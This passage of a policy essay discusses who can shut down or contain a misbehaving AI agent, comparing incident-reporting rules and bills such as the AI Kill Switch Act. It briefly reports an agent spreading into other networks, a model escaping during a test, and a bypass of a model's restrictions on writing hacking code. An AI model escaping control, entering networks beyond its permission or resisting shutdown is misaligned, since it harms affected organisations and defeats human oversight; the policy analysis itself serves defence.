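The order also had drawbacks. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, writes that hospitals were using Fable when it became unavailable and that the government presented its evidence verbally. Commerce lifted the controls after two and a half weeks of negotiation without publishing what had triggered them. She wants written notice, time for the company to fix the problem and a right of appeal. Those safeguards suit the flaw in that case, which was a way around Fable's restrictions on writing hacking code.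 They would be too slow for an agent spreading overnight. It would make more sense then to stop the model first and review the order within days.

### What must developers report?

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that California's Senate Bill 53 makes loss of control one of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk. The rules differ in what they cover and how fast they work:

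| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury, and some other serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
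| The 2022 US reporting law | Nothing, unless the developer is itself a victim | 72 hours, once in force |

California's main duty probably doesn't apply in Alder's case because nobody has been hurt. The 24-hour rule might apply if staff at a utility lost track of the chlorine. Ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and European reports go to the EU's AI Office. Neither route automatically brings in the FBI or CISA, so the agencies that lead the American response might be the last to hear.

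Even a strict reporting deadline applies only to incidents the developer has noticed. OpenAI, for example, could not have reported the Hugging Face break-in until days after it happened.

### The case that the present arrangements are enough

One argument for the present arrangements is that responders usually contain an attack before they know who is behind it. Federal agencies did this with Orion, and so did Hugging Face with its intruder. RAND's players cared most about attribution, but they still found useful things to do without it.

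So far, AI systems have also broken in through familiar weaknesses, and ordinary security measures would stop an AI agent as well as a person. If Alder's customer had not left a supplier's password in an old file, the incident might never have started. This is a strong reason to spend money on ordinary security before creating new institutions.

Developers can often cut off their own models faster than any agency could act. Large models need expensive hardware, so only a limited number of companies can host them, and officials can call those companies. Anthropic closed the accounts of the hackers who misused Claude in 2025 without needing a new law. Few companies would refuse to stop an agent that was interfering with drinking water, if only because they could be sued.

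Overlap also helps because responders with different information can catch different things. The victim caught the Hugging Face intrusion when the developer missed it, and British government testers found another case. PPD-41 is also flexible enough that any two agencies on the Cyber Response Group could request a coordination group for Alder's incident within hours and include the company on the call.

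These arguments are convincing for an incident like Alder's, in which one company hosts the model, its staff answer the phone and the agent doesn't resist. They are weaker if anyone can download the model, or if the developer is asleep or doesn't believe the caller. Judging by what happened in 2026, a developer may take days to recognise its own model. Backup also depends on someone having the right information, and 30 victims who each see one stolen password may all miss the same thing.

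The defence also relies on incidents staying small. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI accidents may become a routine feature of complex systems. If so, the agencies would get regular practice, but they would also have to handle many incidents at once. Private response firms were already turning victims away in October.

### Which changes would help most?

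Agreeing on containment in advance would probably do the most good for the least money, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the cause. Alder could set its service to pause any agent that logs in to an account its customer doesn't own, until a person has checked. A false alarm would leave one customer's servers unattended for a while. Utilities could decide which computers staff may disconnect without asking a manager, as Canadian and American officials have advised, and practise doing it. Broader rules carry more risk, and one that paused every customer's agent at once could cause the kind of outage that the CrowdStrike update did.

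The value of naming one lead depends on what the lead would do. A single commander would need powers that Congress has given to different agencies, and countries with one central cyber agency have not clearly recovered faster. A single contact for AI developers would be much easier to arrange. CISA is the natural choice because the urgent job is containment. The FBI would join the same call, much as other regulators listened in when the Energy Department held briefings with Colonial. CISA would need more staff who understand AI, and RAND's players noted that most people with that knowledge work for private companies.

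Duties on developers would address the biggest gap. Useful duties might include monitoring models during tests as well as after release, keeping logs, staffing a phone line at all hours, and telling CISA within a few hours when a model enters someone else's network. Companies would object that early reports are often wrong and could be used against them in court. Congress could limit how regulators and plaintiffs use these reports, as it did for shared threat information in the 2015 law.

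The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. It would require large developers to stay able to shut down their models and to report incidents within 15 days. Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, which would help the FBI.

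The bill has a gap because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only developers that earned at least $500 million the previous year from a system they offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. CISA could argue that a test ends once the model has escaped, but it might have to win that argument in court. One draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, which may explain the gap.

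Officials also could not give an order until they decided that an incident "has occurred", so a credible warning would not be enough. That limit protects companies from orders based on rumours. If Congress kept it, developers would need their own circuit-breakers for the first few hours.

Other proposals are less developed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and widening incident reporting. In Congress, an outline of the SAFE AI Act would let officials stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither proposal defines what evidence would justify an order. This is a fair criticism, and the European exercises suggest that officials would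 lose time without such a definition.

In early 2025, before the 2026 incidents, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 specialists for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026) and found limited optimism about the feasibility of legal remedies. The politics have changed since then. Lieu, who wants his bill passed before this Congress ends in early January, will join the House Democratic leadership that month, but the bill was still in committee in late November. The president could act sooner by amending PPD-41 to name a contact for AI developers and to say who may call a developer outside business hours.
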